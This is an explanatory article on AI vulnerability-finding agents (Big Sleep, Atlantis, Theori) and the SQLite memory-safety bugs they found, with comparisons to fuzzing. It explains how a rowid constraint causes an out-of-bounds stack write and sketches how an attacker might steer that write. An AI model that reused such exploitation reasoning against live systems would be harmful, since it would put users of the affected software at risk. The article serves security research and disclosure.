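When someone queries `generate_series`, SQLite calls `seriesBestIndex` with a list of constraints, which are conditions such as "start equals 1". Each constraint has a column number, `iColumn`: 0 for the value, 1 for the start of the sequence, 2 for the stop and 3 for the step. The function uses an array called `aIdx` to record which constraint in the list belongs to which column. In outline:

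```c
iCol = pConstraint->iColumn - 1;    // start, stop, step become 0, 1, 2
assert( iCol>=0 && iCol<=2 );       // debug builds only
...
aIdx[iCol] = i;                     // i = position in the list of constraints
```

A query can also set a condition on the rowid, the number that identifies a row, and SQLite gives the rowid the column number -1. Subtracting 1 gives an index of -2. A release build omits the assertion, and C does not check array bounds, so the program writes to `aIdx[-2]`. Each entry is four bytes, so the write lands eight bytes before the start of the array. The sanitizer output in Google's bug report, Glazunov (2024), *SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow*, confirms this, showing the start of the array at byte 32 of the function's stack frame and the write at byte 24.

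In Google's tests, that spot held `pConstraint`, a pointer to the constraint that the loop is currently examining. The stray write replaces the lower half of the pointer with `i`, a small number, so on its next pass the loop reads a constraint from the corrupted address. Google judged this likely exploitable.

Google does not describe an attack in detail, but the code suggests one. If an attacker could place data at the address in the damaged pointer, the loop would treat that data as a constraint and use a column number from it to decide where to write next. The attacker could then choose where the misplaced write lands, instead of being limited to a fixed position. The Atlantis bug gives an attacker no similar control, because it only reads from address zero.

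Exploiting the bug depends on the layout of the stack, which varies with the compiler and its settings, and the query needs another constraint after the one on the rowid. Google describes no working exploit. Glazunov calls the impact limited because SQLite enables `generate_series` by default only in its command-line program, not in the library that applications include.

### A flaw less than seven weeks old

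Google's bug did not exist yet when Atlantis ran. The copy of *series.c* in the Linux distribution Debian, taken from SQLite 3.46.1 (13 August 2024), skips every constraint whose column number is below 1, which covers the value and the rowid.

On 22 August, Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator, changed the function to let it use conditions on the value to shorten the sequence. Hipp gives the date in a reply to Lindbergh (2025), *An incompatible generate_series change*. In the 5 October code that Glazunov quotes, the function handles column 0 separately and no longer skips -1, so a condition on the rowid reaches the subtraction. The August change, made 16 days after SQLite's developers fixed the Atlantis bug, almost certainly caused this.

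SC Media dates both Google's report and the repair to 9 October, when the flaw was 48 days old. That date fits the deadline in Glazunov's report, 7 January 2025, which is 90 days later. SQLite (2024) included the new `generate_series` in version 3.47.0, released on 21 October, 12 days after the repair. Debian's later *series.c*, from an encrypted variant of SQLite, again catches every column number below 1 and treats a condition on the rowid like one on the value.

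The same August change contained another mistake, which did reach users. A query for values below 5.5 left out 5, because SQLite rounded the limit down to 5 and then looked for smaller numbers. Lindbergh reported this in March 2025, five months after the release. The mistake produced a wrong answer without any illegal memory access, so a sanitizer would not have detected it.

### Why fuzzers had missed it

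The query that triggers Google's bug is one line long, so the researchers investigated why SQLite's extensive fuzzing had not found it. The OSS-Fuzz harness does not include `generate_series`. Another harness, `fuzzingshell.c`, contained an older copy of `seriesBestIndex` without the flaw. SQLite's developers also have a configuration for running the fuzzer AFL on the command-line program, but few people seem to use it. The first two harnesses could not have found the bug however long they ran, whereas the researchers had given Big Sleep a program that contained it.

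To make the comparison fairer, the researchers ran AFL on the command-line program themselves. They checked that the starting inputs included the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. After 150 CPU-hours, AFL had not found the bug. They then made the task easier, for instance by adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary. They concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from an example very close to the crashing query.

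A condition on the stop of the sequence and a condition on the rowid run the same lines of `seriesBestIndex` and differ only in the number in `iCol`. A fuzzer that looks for inputs reaching new code therefore gets no sign that it is getting closer to the bug.

Still, 150 CPU-hours is a small test, about a fifth of the roughly 770 processor-hours a system had per project in the AIxCC semifinal. Google also concedes that AFL is poorly suited to SQL, because SQLite's parser rejects most of the inputs AFL generates. The Big Sleep team itself thought a fuzzer written for the target would probably be "at least as effective" at finding vulnerabilities. The experiment is decent evidence that a general-purpose fuzzer would not have found this bug soon, but it does not show that the agent was better than fuzzing.

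### The two finds side by side

| | Atlantis, August 2024 | Big Sleep, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of flaw | Null pointer dereference (a read) | Stack buffer underflow (a write) |
| Severity | Crash only | Likely exploitable, according to Google |
| Part of SQLite | Trigram tokenizer in FTS5, an optional module | `generate_series`, on by default only in the command-line program |
| Age when found | More than three years | 48 days |
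| In a release? | Yes | No |
| Human preparation | Organisers supplied the harness; nobody intervened during the run | Researchers selected the commits and the build |
| Knowledge of the target | Team did not expect SQLite | Researchers chose SQLite; the model already knew it well |
| Method | Unclear, probably a fuzzer | Language model reading code and running tests |
| Patch | Atlantis wrote one, possibly after the contest | Google reports none by the agent |
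| Time from report to fix | About 76 minutes | Same day |

The bug Google found was clearly the more serious flaw in the code. It is less obvious which was worse for users, because the bug Atlantis found had been in released versions of SQLite for years, while Google's never reached a release. Neither was likely to harm many people.

Atlantis had much more autonomy than Big Sleep. It had to handle an unfamiliar project on its own, whereas Google's researchers picked the project and prepared the material for Big Sleep. Google Project Zero also noticed that the model's prior knowledge of SQLite let it take shortcuts. In several runs, it went straight to `generate_series` when writing tests. The researchers admit that working out how to trigger the flaw would not have been trivial for them, even after it was explained.

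Google published excerpts from Big Sleep's log that show a language model making a guess, failing, trying another approach and explaining the crash, but nothing similar is available for Atlantis.

### Who was first

Google announced the find on 1 November 2024 and said it believed this was the first public example of its kind, in which an AI agent had discovered an "exploitable" memory error that nobody knew about in software many people use. SC Media reported the claim without the word "public" and without saying that it was only Google's belief.

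The word "exploitable" in Google's claim most clearly rules out the Atlantis bug. Google mentions that bug in the next sentence of its announcement, so it was not hiding the precedent. If a fuzzer found the Atlantis bug, the words "AI agent" would rule it out too. But Google's wording is generous to its own find in one respect. SQLite is widely used, but the flaw Google found was in an unreleased development version, while the Atlantis bug was in the SQLite that people had.

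Alfredo Ortega had made a rival claim in August, before Google's announcement, in a reply to Wheeler's message about the AIxCC results. Ortega reported having used the language model Mistral-Medium almost six months earlier to find a heap overflow in the kernel of the OpenBSD operating system. A heap overflow is an access past the end of a block of memory that a program reserved while running. Ortega linked to a description of the flaw and to the open-source tool that found it.

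That would put Ortega's find in late February 2024, well before either SQLite bug was found. Whether it disproves Google's claim depends on how the claim's terms are defined. The message calls the program a "simple tool" and does not mention whether an attacker could exploit the overflow. If the tool only showed code to a model and collected its comments, it was not an agent like Big Sleep. OpenBSD also has far fewer users than SQLite.

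Google's claim may therefore be true as worded, but most of its qualifiers are necessary. If Ortega's account is accurate, neither Big Sleep nor Atlantis was the first to find an unknown memory flaw in real software with a language model. Such a claim for Atlantis would also require evidence that a language model was responsible for its find.

### Later finds in SQLite

Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw in 2025, and this one was in released versions. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability Before Hackers Act* (2025) reports that Google announced it on 15 July as CVE-2025-6965, with a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-6965*, a query with more aggregate terms, such as sums and counts, than available columns could corrupt memory. SQLite fixed the flaw in version 3.50.2, and Debian also fixed its package of the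 older version 3.40.1. As with the two 2024 flaws, an attacker would need a way to run their own SQL.

Theori's agents found more SQLite bugs during a practice round for the 2025 AIxCC final. The organisers had supplied a harness that could run any SQL query and a copy of SQLite with planted flaws. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) reports that the agents also found many crashes nobody had planted. Most did not matter for security, but at least two did, and SQLite's developers fixed those on 5 August 2025.

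Both flaws were in zipfile, an extension for reading and writing zip archives:

- One was a write past the end of a buffer, which the agents triggered with a query containing about 64,000 letters "A".
- The other was a read outside a buffer. To trigger it, an agent had to build a corrupt zip file and embed it in an SQL query as hexadecimal digits.

Theori argues that fuzzers would have had great difficulty finding either bug. This is easy to believe for the corrupt archive, since a fuzzer would have to get the SQL and most of the zip format right at once.

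These finds are better evidence of what language models can do alone than the Atlantis bug is. Theori's system received the code without its commit history, no human sorted the reports, and the agents wrote the triggering inputs without help from a fuzzer. One agent checked and expanded a vague initial bug report, then three others raced to produce a crash. The system started writing a patch for the first flaw before it had a crashing input. Once it had one, it found that the patch was incomplete and tried again. In 2024 the Big Sleep team had considered an open-ended search a poor fit for the models of the day, but less than a year later Theori's agents did not need a seed commit to find these bugs.

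For 2026, it is harder to tell which bugs AI found. CVE-2026-11824 is a heap buffer overflow in FTS5, the module where Atlantis found its bug, and a crafted database file can trigger it when a program searches the file. ZeroPath's *SQLite FTS5 Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Underflow* (2026) credits a person, Ashish Kunwar, and does not mention AI being used to find the bug. The article is AI-generated and carries a warning that it may contain errors. Without better evidence, this bug should not be counted as an AI find.

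Willison (2026), in *sqlite AGENTS.md*, describes a file of instructions for AI agents that SQLite's developers added to their code in May 2026. The developers refuse code written by agents but accept agents' bug reports that include a reproducible test case, which is close to AIxCC's rule. SQLite's forum had received so many AI-generated reports of varying quality that the developers opened a separate forum for bugs, where Hipp was fixing problems in quick succession.

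On 29 July, Hipp (2026) complained in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* of dozens of fictitious SQLite entries in the CVE catalogue. A random sample contained no valid ones, and the Linux company SUSE told Hipp that it had run many of the entries through Anthropic's Claude, which classified them as fabricated. The catalogue's operators, who had never contacted SQLite's developers, removed the entries within a week.
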